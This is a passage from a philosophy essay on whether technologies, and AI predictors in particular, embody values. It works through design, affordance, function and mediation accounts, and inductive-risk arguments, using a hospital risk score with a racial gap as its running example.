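People's values also change. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) describes explainability as a new value that emerged in response to machine learning that people found opaque. An old risk score that a nurse can add up by hand now looks admirably explainable. But if its designers only wanted something quick, it doesn't embody explainability on the intention account.

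The third objection concerns copies. Suppose one team designs a patient score to be fair, and a second company copies the file because it wants a cheap product to sell. Both programs give every patient the same number, but if intentions matter, the original embodies fairness and the copy may not. Kroes and van de Poel could point to the wedding ring, which shows that two identical things can differ in extrinsic value. But a ring matters to its owner because of its history, while a patient who needs a nurse has no reason to care about the history of the score. I find this the strongest of the three objections, and software is so easy to copy that such cases are common.

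Tollon adds that if designers' intentions determine which values a technology embodies, the values seem to be in the designers' heads and there is little point in attributing them to the technology. Pitt made much the same argument about Moses and his bridges.

### What an artefact makes possible

Klenk proposes to base embodied values on affordances instead. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but what counts as knee height differs between a child and an adult, so an affordance depends on the user as well as the object. As a comparison of probabilities, the condition is roughly that an artefact *x* affords an action *A* to a person in circumstances *C* if

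P(the person does *A* | they try to, in *C*, with *x*) > P(the person does *A* | they try to, in *C*, without *x*).

An artefact embodies a positive value if there is reason to welcome the ability it gives people, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An assault rifle makes someone who tries to kill much more likely to succeed, so it embodies a negative value, whatever its inventor intended.

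This is true even if nobody uses the artefact. An empty chair still affords sitting, just as a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red because it would look red to a normal observer in normal light. So Klenk, unlike an instrumentalist, could criticise a score for what it would enable hospital staff to do, even if the hospital never switched it on.

The three objections to intentions don't affect the affordance account. Researchers can test an artefact to find out what it enables people to do, and they don't need to ask its designers. An artefact's affordances change as its users and surroundings change, and two identical copies in the same circumstances always have the same affordances.

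The account also handles the recommender better. Klenk's condition concerns abilities that an artefact gives people, but the same comparison also works for abilities it takes away. If people who try to find out what is true succeed less often with the recommender than without it, there is reason to object to it. A chronological feed might not have this effect, so the objection can apply to one system and not the other, even though nobody designed either for truth or untruth.

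### Too many values

Van de Poel keeps intentions in his account because otherwise a bread knife, which makes killing easier, would embody the disvalue of killing. Almost anything can be misused, so if every possible misuse counted, artefacts would embody far too many values. This result would support Pitt's weaker thesis.

Klenk discusses a short film in which a murderer spends years killing a man with a spoon. Spoons do afford killing, in a sense, but only in absurd circumstances. He therefore wants to grade affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed and how normal the circumstances are. An assault rifle scores high on all three measures, while a spoon scores very low.

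The bread knife is a harder case, because a kitchen is a normal setting and a knife works well as a weapon there. Klenk can say that the knife also affords making lunch, which people do far more often, but then we need some way to weigh one affordance against another. He also concedes there is little hope of defining "normal" without relying on judgements about what matters. Van de Poel has a similar difficulty with "proper use", since both accounts need a standard for which uses count and can't get it from the artefact alone.

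Tollon suggests two refinements. The first is to ask whether an affordance is meaningful to a person, given their history and concerns. The same forest path can be a way out for one walker and the way home for another. The second is to ask how forceful the affordance is, or how strongly the artefact draws or pushes the person towards the action. Tollon thinks an assault rifle and a small handgun both afford lethal force, but that the rifle does so more forcefully.

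Force matters for cases that the formula above misses. Tollon cites a British change to workplace pensions, which enrolled employees unless they opted out and raised participation among eligible private-sector workers by 37%. Anyone who tried to join before the change probably could have, so it gave people hardly any new ability. It changed what they did when they weren't trying to do anything in particular. To capture this, we have to compare how often people do *A* with and without the artefact, whether or not they are trying to. Tollon mentions recommenders that suggest problematic content as another case where force could help, and many of their users also accept whatever is suggested next.

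### Functions that nobody intended

Heyndels keeps the idea of function but doesn't require functions to be intended. He distinguishes two senses of the word. In one, a thing's function explains why it exists, as switching lights on and off explains why there are light switches. In the other, its function is whatever it contributes to a larger system, as a battery contributes to a car's ability to carry people. Either kind may be unintended. A totem pole can strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and survive partly for that reason, without anyone in the tribe knowing.

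Most of the artefacts that philosophers cite as value-laden, such as sea dikes, have a function that their makers intended, and most people still use them for it. But Heyndels also counts as functions harmful contributions that nobody intended. A technology that helps sustain social inequality goes against the value of fairness, even if its designers meant well. Researchers can find such functions by collecting data and ruling out other explanations, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

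Heyndels's account faces a difficulty because artefacts contribute to so many larger systems. He notes that a water bottle on a desk contributes to its owner's health, but presumably also to her sports club, her employer and the global economy. He keeps the list short by focusing on contributions to harmful inequality, but this picks out functions that already matter morally, and a critic could ask why the bottle doesn't embody economic growth. Heyndels could answer that the bottle makes almost no difference to the economy, while the score makes a large difference to who gets a nurse. That seems right, but it brings his account close to Klenk's, since both then depend on how much difference the artefact makes.

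He also says that blaming the artefact does not excuse its makers. Designers who did not know that their product would add to inequality can still be at fault for not knowing, especially if they release something new to a great many people.

### When training replaces the blueprint

A bridge's designed properties, such as its clearance, are clear because somebody wrote them on a drawing. A trained model, by contrast, may have millions of numerical weights, and nobody chose any of them. Its developers chose what to predict, which records to learn from and how heavily to penalise each kind of error, and an optimisation procedure found the weights.

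The model's behaviour can still have designed properties. The classifier with a doubled penalty for missing patients who return to hospital is an example. Nobody specified its higher scores in advance, but they result from a choice the developers made for the sake of caution, and retraining with equal penalties would remove them. If the higher scores do lead staff to miss fewer patients, the classifier meets Kroes and van de Poel's conditions as fully as a dike does. Van de Poel says something closer to the opposite about machines that learn their ethics from their surroundings, which in his view embody no values at first and may pick up bad ones as well as good ones. The classifier shows that this would be wrong as a general rule about models.

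This suggests that a property of a trained system is designed if it depends on a choice the developers made in training, so that a different choice would have removed or reduced it. By this test, the racial gap in the hospital's scores is designed, since a better target would have narrowed it, but it isn't intended. Kroes and van de Poel compare such properties to the pollution from cars, which results from the cars' design although nobody wants it. They set these properties aside because they need only intended properties to refute Pitt.

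That leaves out a great deal in trained systems. An engineer who specifies a clearance of nine feet knows how high the bridge will be, but a developer who specifies a target and some data doesn't know in detail how the model will treat different patients until someone tests it. We should therefore expect trained systems to have many more properties than bridges do that follow from the design without anyone having intended them.

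The developers may say that they were only trying to predict accurately. Some philosophers argue that moral or social values must also play a part, because the data never determine a single conclusion for a learning algorithm to draw. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some of these arguments too quick, because the aim of learning what is true already justifies part of an algorithm's design. But he also finds that putting this aim into practice inevitably involves value judgements of other kinds.

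### What the hospital's score embodies

On Kroes and van de Poel's account, whether the score embodies a moral value depends on what the developers were trying to build. If they only wanted to predict spending, the score is like the hygrometer and embodies none. If they wanted to get help to the sickest patients, it resembles a pacemaker that works in some patients and not in others. In either case it doesn't embody racism, because nobody designed it to disadvantage Black patients. Van de Poel would say that it fails to embody fair treatment and that the developers must redesign it now that the harm is known.

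An affordance theorist would compare what the staff can do with and without the score. Suppose they find half of the sickest patients of each race when they go through the records by hand. With the score, they find 75% of the sickest White patients and 40% of the sickest Black patients. If a quarter of the sickest patients are Black and the rest are White, the staff now find about 66% overall. There is reason to welcome the score because it helps them find more of the sickest patients overall, and reason to object to it because they find fewer of the sickest Black patients.

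But the result depends on what the hospital would do without the score. If the staff had found only 30% of the sickest Black patients by hand, the same score, with no change to the software, would help both groups, though it would still help White patients more. The score should also be compared with a better one that the hospital could use. Obermeyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they calculated the effect of removing the disparity. A score can improve on the old procedure and still be unfair compared with an alternative that the developers could have built.

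Heyndels can judge the score more harshly without knowing what the developers wanted, because the score contributes to an existing inequality in health care and so goes against fairness. The developers may also be to blame for not knowing this.

Tollon's idea of force applies to the hospital's rules as much as to its software. The same prediction has much more force when it automatically puts a patient on the list than when it only refers the patient to a doctor. Its force on the doctor depends on how she interprets the number and whether it changes how she sees the patient.

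## Mediation: how a system shapes what its users see and do

Mediation theory studies questions such as how a number changes what a doctor sees in her patient. The American philosopher Don Ihde laid the groundwork by studying how people relate to the world through particular devices, whereas earlier philosophers had made sweeping claims about technology in general. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended this work to ethics. Both start from devices in use, so they spend little time on what values a device might contain when no one is using it.

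### Four relations

Ihde distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a University of Twente course text, explains them with diagrams. In an embodiment relation, which Ihde diagrams as (human – technology) → world, the device almost becomes part of the person. We look through a microscope rather than at it, and we speak to a friend through the phone rather than to the phone.

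In a hermeneutic relation, a person reads the device to learn about something else: human → (technology – world). A metal detector's beep represents metal, but only to someone who knows what it means. In an alterity relation, the person deals with the device itself, as when getting money from a cash machine, and the rest of the world recedes: human → technology (world). In a background relation, the device affects everyone in the room but nobody pays attention to it, as with central heating: human (technology / world).

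A doctor mostly reads the hospital's score as she would a thermometer, to learn about the patient. She can check a thermometer by putting a hand on the patient's forehead, but nobody can feel how much care a patient will need next year. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, makes a similar point about radio telescopes, which detect radiation invisible to the eye. Astronomers can't see the original to compare it with the telescope's image, so they can only interpret the image.

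People can relate to the same system in more than one way. Someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer to learn about the world, but is also having something like a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies Verbeek's phrase "active mediators" to search engines, because the order of the results influences what people see. The hospital's score can also operate in the background. When a high score puts a patient on the list automatically, no doctor has to read it, and a patient who scores too low for a referral may never learn that there was a score.

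Ihde also thought that a technology has no identity apart from its use. He called this multistability and compared it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to face first one way and then the other. Inventors developed the typewriter and the telephone for people who were blind or hard of hearing, and then other people adopted them. Similarly, a hospital could use a risk score to decide whom to offer help, while an insurer could use the same score to find customers it wants to drop.

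### The gun and the scan

Verbeek's main claim in *Morality in Design* (2008) is that technologies help to make a situation and the people in it what they are for one another. He illustrates this with the slogan about guns that Pitt half defends. Verbeek grants that nobody would hold a gun responsible for a shooting, but he thinks opponents of guns also have a point, since fewer fights would end in murder in a society without guns. A gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and the person facing it into a potential victim, so it changes the fight before anyone fires. He concludes that when one person shoots another, the agency lies in the shooter and the gun together.

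His most detailed case is ultrasound scanning in pregnancy. When he wrote, Dutch couples could have two routine scans. At 10 to 12 weeks, staff worked out the age of the fetus and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold in its neck, usually along with a blood test. At 20 weeks, they examined its whole body for defects. Abortion was legal, under certain conditions, until 24 weeks.

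According to Verbeek, the scan presents the fetus as a person. At 11 weeks the fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn and seems to float free of its mother's body. The scan also presents it as a patient, because staff describe it in terms of measurements and risks. The parents' role changes too, because they now have to decide whether to have the child they were expecting. They can't escape the decision by refusing the scan, because refusing is also a choice, and other people may think it irresponsible. Even parents who only want the due date will find it hard not to study the face of whoever is looking at the screen.

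The scan can push parents in different directions. Finding a defect may lead them to consider an abortion. Seeing what looks like a baby may make them more attached to the fetus, which is why anti-abortion campaigners use such images. Parents who want to be certain about Down's syndrome need a further test, which carries a risk of miscarriage of about 1 in 250, in many cases higher than the risk of Down's syndrome itself. Verbeek infers that many parents implicitly care more about ruling out the condition than about the risk of losing a healthy child.

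Much of this is Verbeek's interpretation, though he draws on other researchers' studies of pregnancy. He also says that the 20-week scan appears to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a cleft lip, but his source is a newspaper. And the scanner makes parents decision-makers only if the law allows them to choose. In a country that banned abortion, they could see the same image and learn the same risks without having the same choice.

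### Delegating rules to things

Verbeek takes the gun debate from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), Latour describes trying to drive without a seat belt. A light flashed and an alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he gave in and put the belt on. He asks whether the morality was in him or in the car, and answers that he, the car, its engineers and the police together made him behave.

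Latour calls it delegation when people hand a task over to a thing. He suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. If doors had no hinges, visitors would have to knock a hole in the wall and rebuild it behind them. With hinges they only have to push, but they forget to close the door. The owner can hire a porter, who costs money and may fall asleep, or install a strong spring. The spring closes the door every time, but it slams it in the face of anyone who follows too closely. Latour's word for the behaviour that a device imposes on its users is prescription.

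His thought experiment also applies to the hospital. Without the score, somebody would have to read thousands of records, decide whose need was greatest and defend the decision. The hospital has delegated this work to software, along with a rule about who comes first. Just as the spring suits quick visitors, a score that predicts spending suits patients who see a doctor whenever they are ill.

### No goals and no intentions

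Mediation theory does not require artefacts to have goals. Verbeek attributes a kind of intentionality to them in the sense of the Latin *intendere*, to direct, and he accepts that they are not conscious and cannot do anything deliberately. For example, an ultrasound scan can direct the parents' attention to a fold in the fetus's neck without having any goal.

The designers need not have intended the effect either. A revolving door is designed to keep out cold air, but it also keeps out people in wheelchairs. Energy-saving bulbs increased electricity use because people put them in gardens and other places they used to leave dark. Mobile phones led young people to make fewer appointments with each other, which the phones' designers had not planned. In a reply to critics in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Verbeek adds that engineers did not originally develop ultrasound for medical diagnosis,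 and certainly not to change how people decide about abortion.

In this respect mediation is closer to affordances than to the account based on designers' intentions. But besides the actions that a thing makes easier, it covers what people notice and what others hold them responsible for. A technology can even mediate when nobody uses it. Verbeek mentions lawsuits in which children sued their parents or doctors over having been born. Once a prenatal test exists, not taking it becomes a decision that people can criticise. Verbeek could say much the same of a score that a hospital buys and never switches on, since patients can now ask why the hospital doesn't use it.

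### Reading an algorithm's output

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, apply these ideas to AI with the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several measures of fairness that conflict. To choose between them, the agency has to know which people are most vulnerable and what kinds of unfairness are likely. Even with a well-chosen measure, the system's fairness also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal.

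Kudina and van de Poel take from mediation theory the view that technologies help shape people's moral intuitions and decisions, and even what their values mean. Search engines may do this even though they only answer queries. In van de Poel's account, the internet began with the value of storing everything forever. Then people suffered for it, for example by losing a teaching job over an old photo showing bottles of alcohol. Around 2014, court cases against Google made a "right to be forgotten" more general and lasting.

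In the collection that Kudina and van de Poel's article introduces, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest how to change the way officials read a score. They discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax agency used a system that wrongly classified many citizens as high-risk. They propose adding warnings, which they call defeaters, to make users less inclined to trust a doubtful output. One kind would appear when the system cannot give an accurate answer, and another when its answer rests on conflicting correlations. In Ihde's terms, users would learn from the warnings how to read the instrument, but its predictions would stay the same.

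### Agents, factors and mountains

Many philosophers think artefacts matter morally but don't want to call them agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, reserves the term "moral agent" for beings that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that are responsible for what they do. A police officer and a speed bump can both slow traffic, but drivers can argue with the officer, whereas they can only get someone to rebuild or remove the bump. Brey worries that calling them both agents obscures this difference.

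Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps bring about a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. For road safety, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that slows cars is an accidental one.

Verbeek replies that he claims only that technologies are involved in moral agency, and that critics confuse this with saying technologies are moral agents. But he also says that humans don't have moral agency on their own, because it arises from their interactions with things. This is harder to accept, because although Verbeek is probably right that technology plays some part in almost every moral decision, it doesn't follow that the technology shares in making the decision. Brey's terms describe the same influence without this difficulty, and they suit a system without goals. In those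 terms, the hospital's score would be an accidental negative factor in the fair treatment of patients.

Martin Peterson, who defends the weak neutrality thesis with Spahn, objects that mountains also direct the people who climb them, yet nobody thinks mountains have intentions. Verbeek answers that he isn't attributing intentions to technologies themselves. He adds that people can design and redesign technologies with their mediating effects in mind, which they can't do with a mountain. We therefore have more reason to criticise the score than to criticise gravity, since somebody could have built the score differently.

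### Who is responsible?

Verbeek thinks that recognising mediation gives people more responsibility, even though sharing agency with things may seem to leave nobody to blame. He discusses Aaron Smith's version of this worry. Smith argued that there is always a human "prime mover" behind an action, though it may be hard to find in complicated situations. Verbeek thinks that looking for a prime mover underestimates technology. FutureLearn's *Can there be ethics in things?* similarly describes technologies as helping human beings to be moral agents.

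On this view, designers have to predict how a product will change what its users see and do, as well as whether it will break. Verbeek thinks these design choices should be subject to public decision-making rather than left to individual designers, because the products affect everyone. Users have some control too. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Verbeek describes freedom as the ability to take a stance towards the things that shape us. For example, parents can use ultrasound only to find out the due date, or they can learn the risk of a condition to prepare for it and refuse the more dangerous test. A doctor could decide to always examine her patient before looking at the score.

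This is a good answer to the charge that mediation theory excuses people in advance, but it is less helpful after something has gone wrong. Verbeek traces every mediated action to the agency of the user, the designer and the artefact. An artefact can't apologise or pay compensation, and he gives no rule for dividing the blame between the user and the designer. Brey says only humans can bear responsibility. Kudina and van de Poel, who accept much of Verbeek's view, also say people remain the moral agents.

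### A broomstick or a superpower

Another objection is that people experience the same technology differently. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and felt less like a potential gunman than like someone carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, carried a pistol as a teenager and wrote that it was "like becoming a superhero". He knew that if he kept carrying it, he would eventually pull the trigger. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and how someone who only knows guns from films could judge.

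Miller intends this as a friendly supplement to mediation theory. A mediation theorist can reply that if technologies are multistable, we should expect a rifle on an army base and a pistol on a dangerous street to be different things to the people who carry them. Verbeek can add that both guns made it possible to kill someone, however it felt to carry them. But if everything depends on the setting, we can learn little about one user from a philosopher's description of another. Some doctors may barely glance at a patient's score while others rely on it almost entirely, and finding out how common each reaction is requires studying many doctors.

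### Values outside the code

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write about the ethics of computing, also start from systems in use, but they deny that anyone can embed values in code. They define a value as something a person or group regards as important, and people keep reinterpreting their values. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to mean that doctors must get informed consent before experimenting on patients. Code is a different kind of thing from a value. A programmer can let 0 stand for male and 1 for female, but only because people agree on what the numbers mean. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that code can't stand for bias at all, because bias appears only when the program runs and people interpret the results.

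Their main example comes from Lambrecht and Tucker's study of an advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, but a social network showed it to fewer women than men. Whenever a user opened a page, an algorithm auctioned the advertising space based on each advertiser's bid and the predicted chance that the user would click. Companies that sell products compete especially hard for young women's attention, so reaching them costs more. If the space costs 50 cents on a man's page and 70 cents on a woman's, an employer who will pay at most 60 cents reaches only men, even though the employer would gladly hire either.

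Johnson and Verdicchio prefer to think of AI as a sociotechnical system, which in this case includes the advertisers, their budgets and common ideas about women and shopping. If AI means only the software, the result seems to come from the code, and better code seems to be the whole solution. They also think values and AI systems produce each other. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, and trolls taught it to post racist messages in less than a day. Racism in society shaped Tay, and Tay in turn gave people a new example of what racism could be. Johnson and Verdicchio are willing to call Tay racist if "Tay" includes the people it learned from.

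They agree with Pitt that values remain in human beings. They think a line of code doesn't contain bias, just as a number on Pitt's blueprint doesn't contain prejudice. They also point out, as Pitt does with his stadium, that different groups find different values in the same thing. Israelis may see their country's Iron Dome missile defence as protecting lives, while others see it as a tool of domination.

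But Pitt treats the tool as separate from its users and traces any fault to somebody's decision or neglect. Johnson and Verdicchio think technology and society are too closely intertwined to be separated in this way. People's values are partly a product of the technologies they live with, and people attribute values to an artefact partly because of its own characteristics. An inquiry into the job advertisement might well fail if it looked only for a culprit, because the employer, the network and the rival advertisers were all doing their ordinary business.

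Johnson and Verdicchio also use the Iron Dome against van de Poel. They ask whether its code would no longer embody the value of protecting lives if attackers found a way past the system, even though the code hadn't changed. Van de Poel can answer that the system would still embody the value but no longer realise it, like a speed bump on a racing circuit. He also doesn't have to place the value in the code, since he too counts people and rules as parts of an AI system.

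The job advertisement also raises a difficulty for their own view. The network could have kept job advertisements out of auctions with shops, or reserved as many views for women as for men. More women would then have seen the advertisement, even if other companies wanted to reach them just as much. This gives us a reason to criticise the code, though it doesn't prove that the code was biased. A design theorist could say that embodying a disvalue just means being open to this kind of criticism.

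### Two verdicts on the hospital

A mediation theorist would say that the hospital's score isn't neutral, even if it is perfectly accurate. A high score makes a patient a candidate for help before anyone has asked how they are, and a low score makes a patient seem to be coping. When a patient falls in the middle band, the doctor has to decide whether to admit them to a programme with too few places. Like the parents who only wanted a due date, she will find it hard to ignore the score once she has seen it.

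The racial gap makes this worse, because some of the patients who most need a second look get a number indicating that they don't need one. Closing the gap would remove that injustice, but doctors would still be gatekeepers, and the hospital would still have to ask whether it wants them to meet patients that way.

Johnson and Verdicchio would say that people have good reason to call the whole arrangement unjust, although there is no racism in the software. The injustice comes from the software together with unequal access to care, the decision to treat spending as a measure of need, and the rules that assign places by score. They accept that redesigning software can solve some problems, so they could welcome a better target for the prediction, such as a count of illnesses. But that count depends on what clinics record, so the hospital would have to work with the clinics as well as the programmers.

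## Whether accuracy alone can fix what a predictor says

One defence of a predictor like the hospital's is that its only job is to be accurate. If the facts alone determined every number it gave, it would have a strong claim to neutrality. People have long defended science in the same way. According to what philosophers call the value-free ideal, moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and how people use the answers, but not the reasoning that leads to those answers.

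### How sure is sure enough?

The classic argument against this ideal is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. Rudner set aside the weaker arguments that scientists choose their problems and have prejudices, because a defender of the ideal can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it.

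We need more confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be, before they exploded the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question this way.

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (Johnson 2024) applies this idea to machine learning. A program that recognises human shapes can be good enough to switch on office lights if it is right 70% of the time, but in a self-driving car it should be nearly perfect. Engineers therefore can't tell from the program's accuracy alone whether it is accurate enough to release.

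Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that inductive risk arises much earlier, when scientists turn what they see into data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Missing real tumours makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while seeing tumours that aren't there leads to needless regulation. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas thinks whoever judges a doubtful slide should consider which mistake would be worse, although she accepts that values matter little where there is hardly any doubt.

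Medical classifiers learn from labels that depend on human judgement. Suppose that out of 100 slides, 10 clearly show tumours and another 10 are doubtful. If a cautious pathologist labels all 20 as tumours, a classifier trained on those labels will give an average tumour probability of 20%. If a stricter colleague labels only the clear cases, the average will be 10%. Making either classifier more accurate only brings its predictions closer to the labels of the pathologist it learned from.

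### Reporting only the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be probable enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. The scientist should instead give both the same probability and let each decide.

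The makers of a risk score can also say that it only gives a number and the staff decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 20% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 20%, which could be mistaken. Douglas adds that scientists often can't say how uncertain they are. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows quite how unreliable. Any estimate of the uncertainty is also uncertain, so somebody still has to judge whether it is good enough.

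Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view. He pointed out that textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving them a probability. Sterkenburg notes that philosophers often cite Jeffrey as recommending that scientists just report probabilities, though Jeffrey wrote only that the argument seems to lead to this view and that the view has great difficulties.

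Jeffrey's defenders can say that having a degree of confidence isn't an act, so there is no decision for values to influence. Their opponents reply that real scientists don't have exact probabilities in their heads and must do something to produce them. Johnson suggests that software might come closer to the ideal, but leaves open whether it could reach it without relying on values.

I think this defence works for the single prediction but not for the predictor. A program doesn't accept anything when it prints 20%, but its developers accepted the program when they decided it had done well enough on their tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds a similar risk in what researchers conclude from test scores. Scores were low in one contest to predict people's life outcomes. Governments may miss chances to make better policy if researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard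 to predict, or waste money on algorithms that harm the people they should help if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite.

Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, and applies it to people advising governments. Advisers have to communicate their results in some form, whatever they privately believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance is around 20% must still choose whether to publish "20%", a range, or the word "unlikely".

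### From a probability to a decision

If the hospital does get a trustworthy probability, it still needs a rule for using it. Jeffrey's rule is to choose the act with the best expected result. Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs extra care, c_FP the cost of a false alarm, when a place goes to someone who didn't need it, and c_FN the cost of missing someone who did. Enrolling the patient has an expected cost of (1−*p*) × c_FP, and not enrolling them has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. The hospital should therefore enrol the patient when

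*p* × c_FN > (1−*p*) × c_FP, or equivalently *p* > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending a nurse is 1/(1+9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. A patient with a probability of 20% gets a nurse under the first threshold but not the second, even though everyone agrees about the probability.

The rule also implies that anyone who uses a threshold *t* is acting as if a missed case were (1−*t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. So if a company sells software with the threshold set at 50%, the software weights the two mistakes equally, even if nobody at the company thought about it.

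This assumes that there are places for everyone above the threshold. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used percentiles instead. If the last patient to get a place automatically has a 40% chance of needing it, the hospital is acting as if a missed case were only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital may not believe that. It may simply lack the money for more nurses, in which case whoever set the budget made the value judgement.

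The threshold also shows the limits of Rudner's reply to Jeffrey. If the hospital acts at 10%, it makes no difference whether a patient's reported probability is 25% or 30%, but reporting 8% instead of 12% leaves the patient without care. So not every decimal place involves a moral judgement, but developers can't tell whether their probabilities are accurate enough without some idea of the probability at which people will act.

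Sometimes the data don't determine a probability. Suppose that 5 out of 100 similar patients are known to have needed care and another 10 moved away, with unknown outcomes. The true rate could be anything from 5% to 15%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 9, the expected loss is between 0.85 and 0.95 for enrolling such a patient and between 0.45 and 1.35 for not enrolling them. Under the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which Jeffrey discusses, the hospital should choose the option whose highest possible expected loss is lowest, so it should enrol the patient. Someone who compared only the lowest possible losses would not enrol them. Jeffrey thought the minimax rule too pessimistic for general use but sensible in some situations, and admitted that nobody had explained which ones.

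The hospital's predictor could avoid this choice by reporting the whole range, but then the staff would have to choose. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) links inductive risk to such gaps in the evidence, and notes that the value-free view of science seems to have lost support among philosophers since 2000.

### Counting some patients twice

Developers can also build a judgement about how bad each kind of error is into the probability itself, as in the double-weighted classifier that Fornasiere and colleagues describe as having a preference. When the true probability is 20%, the classifier outputs 33%, as if it had counted each returning patient twice and learned from 40 returns out of 120 instead of 20 out of 100. For a true probability *p*, it outputs *r* = 2*p*/(1+*p*).

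The reported number passes 50% when the true probability passes one third, which is the right threshold if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that gives returning patients nine times the weight, with a threshold of 50%, picks out the same patients as an unweighted one with a threshold of 10%. The hospital can therefore build its judgement of how bad each error is into either the training or the threshold and get the same decisions.

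But suppose a doctor who reads the number also thinks that missing a patient is twice as bad as a false alarm, so she acts whenever the number is above 33%. If she doesn't know the number already includes the double weight, she will act on every patient with a true probability above 20%, as if a missed case were four times as bad. If she does know, she can recover the true probability as *r*/(2−*r*). If the hospital only ranks patients and takes the top 3%, doubling the weight need not change which patients it picks, because the formula keeps them in the same order.

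LawZero is right to distinguish this classifier from an unweighted one, but training on log likelihood is neutral only relative to the training records. If the developers happened to collect returning patients' records twice as often as other people's, a classifier trained on ordinary log likelihood would also give 33%. Fornasiere and colleagues allow for this when they call a language model free of goals "relative to its training corpus". Somebody has to decide whose records to include, and that decision can have the same effect as adding a weight.

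### Assumptions that aren't values

Every learning method needs assumptions as well as data. Johnson argues that even an assumption that seems innocent, such as a preference for simple theories, can bring in social values. When American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, the researchers who ran the clinical trials had not considered that women's bodies process it differently on average. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have. Johnson traces the error to researchers who simplified by treating the male body as the standard.

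Sterkenburg replies that many assumptions are beliefs about the world, which developers adopt to get things right. His example is a 1989 program that read handwritten digits in postcodes. Its designers built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in another. That is a claim about images, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's moral values. But accuracy did not determine every choice. The designers measured errors in a way that suited their training method, and they had to judge that digits from mail passing through one post office in Buffalo, New York, were representative enough.

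I think the Ambien case supports Sterkenburg more than Johnson. The assumption about women was false, and better research corrected it. Social values may well explain why the correction took twenty years, but accuracy was enough to show that the dose was wrong.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

A predictor can also be accurate about something that nobody should have asked it to predict. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that designing machine-learning systems requires trade-offs that reflect values. According to Sterkenburg's summary, Biddle finds such trade-offs at six stages: framing the problem, choosing the data, weighing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, deciding what form the outputs take, and deciding how open to be about the finished system.

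The problem with the commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 began with the choice of what to predict. Outsiders can rarely examine such algorithms, but these researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm based its scores on the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual costs and with their health, as shown by diagnoses, laboratory tests and measurements such as blood pressure. They counted the score as unbiased if Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill on average. They weren't equally ill, because the algorithm predicted spending rather than illness.

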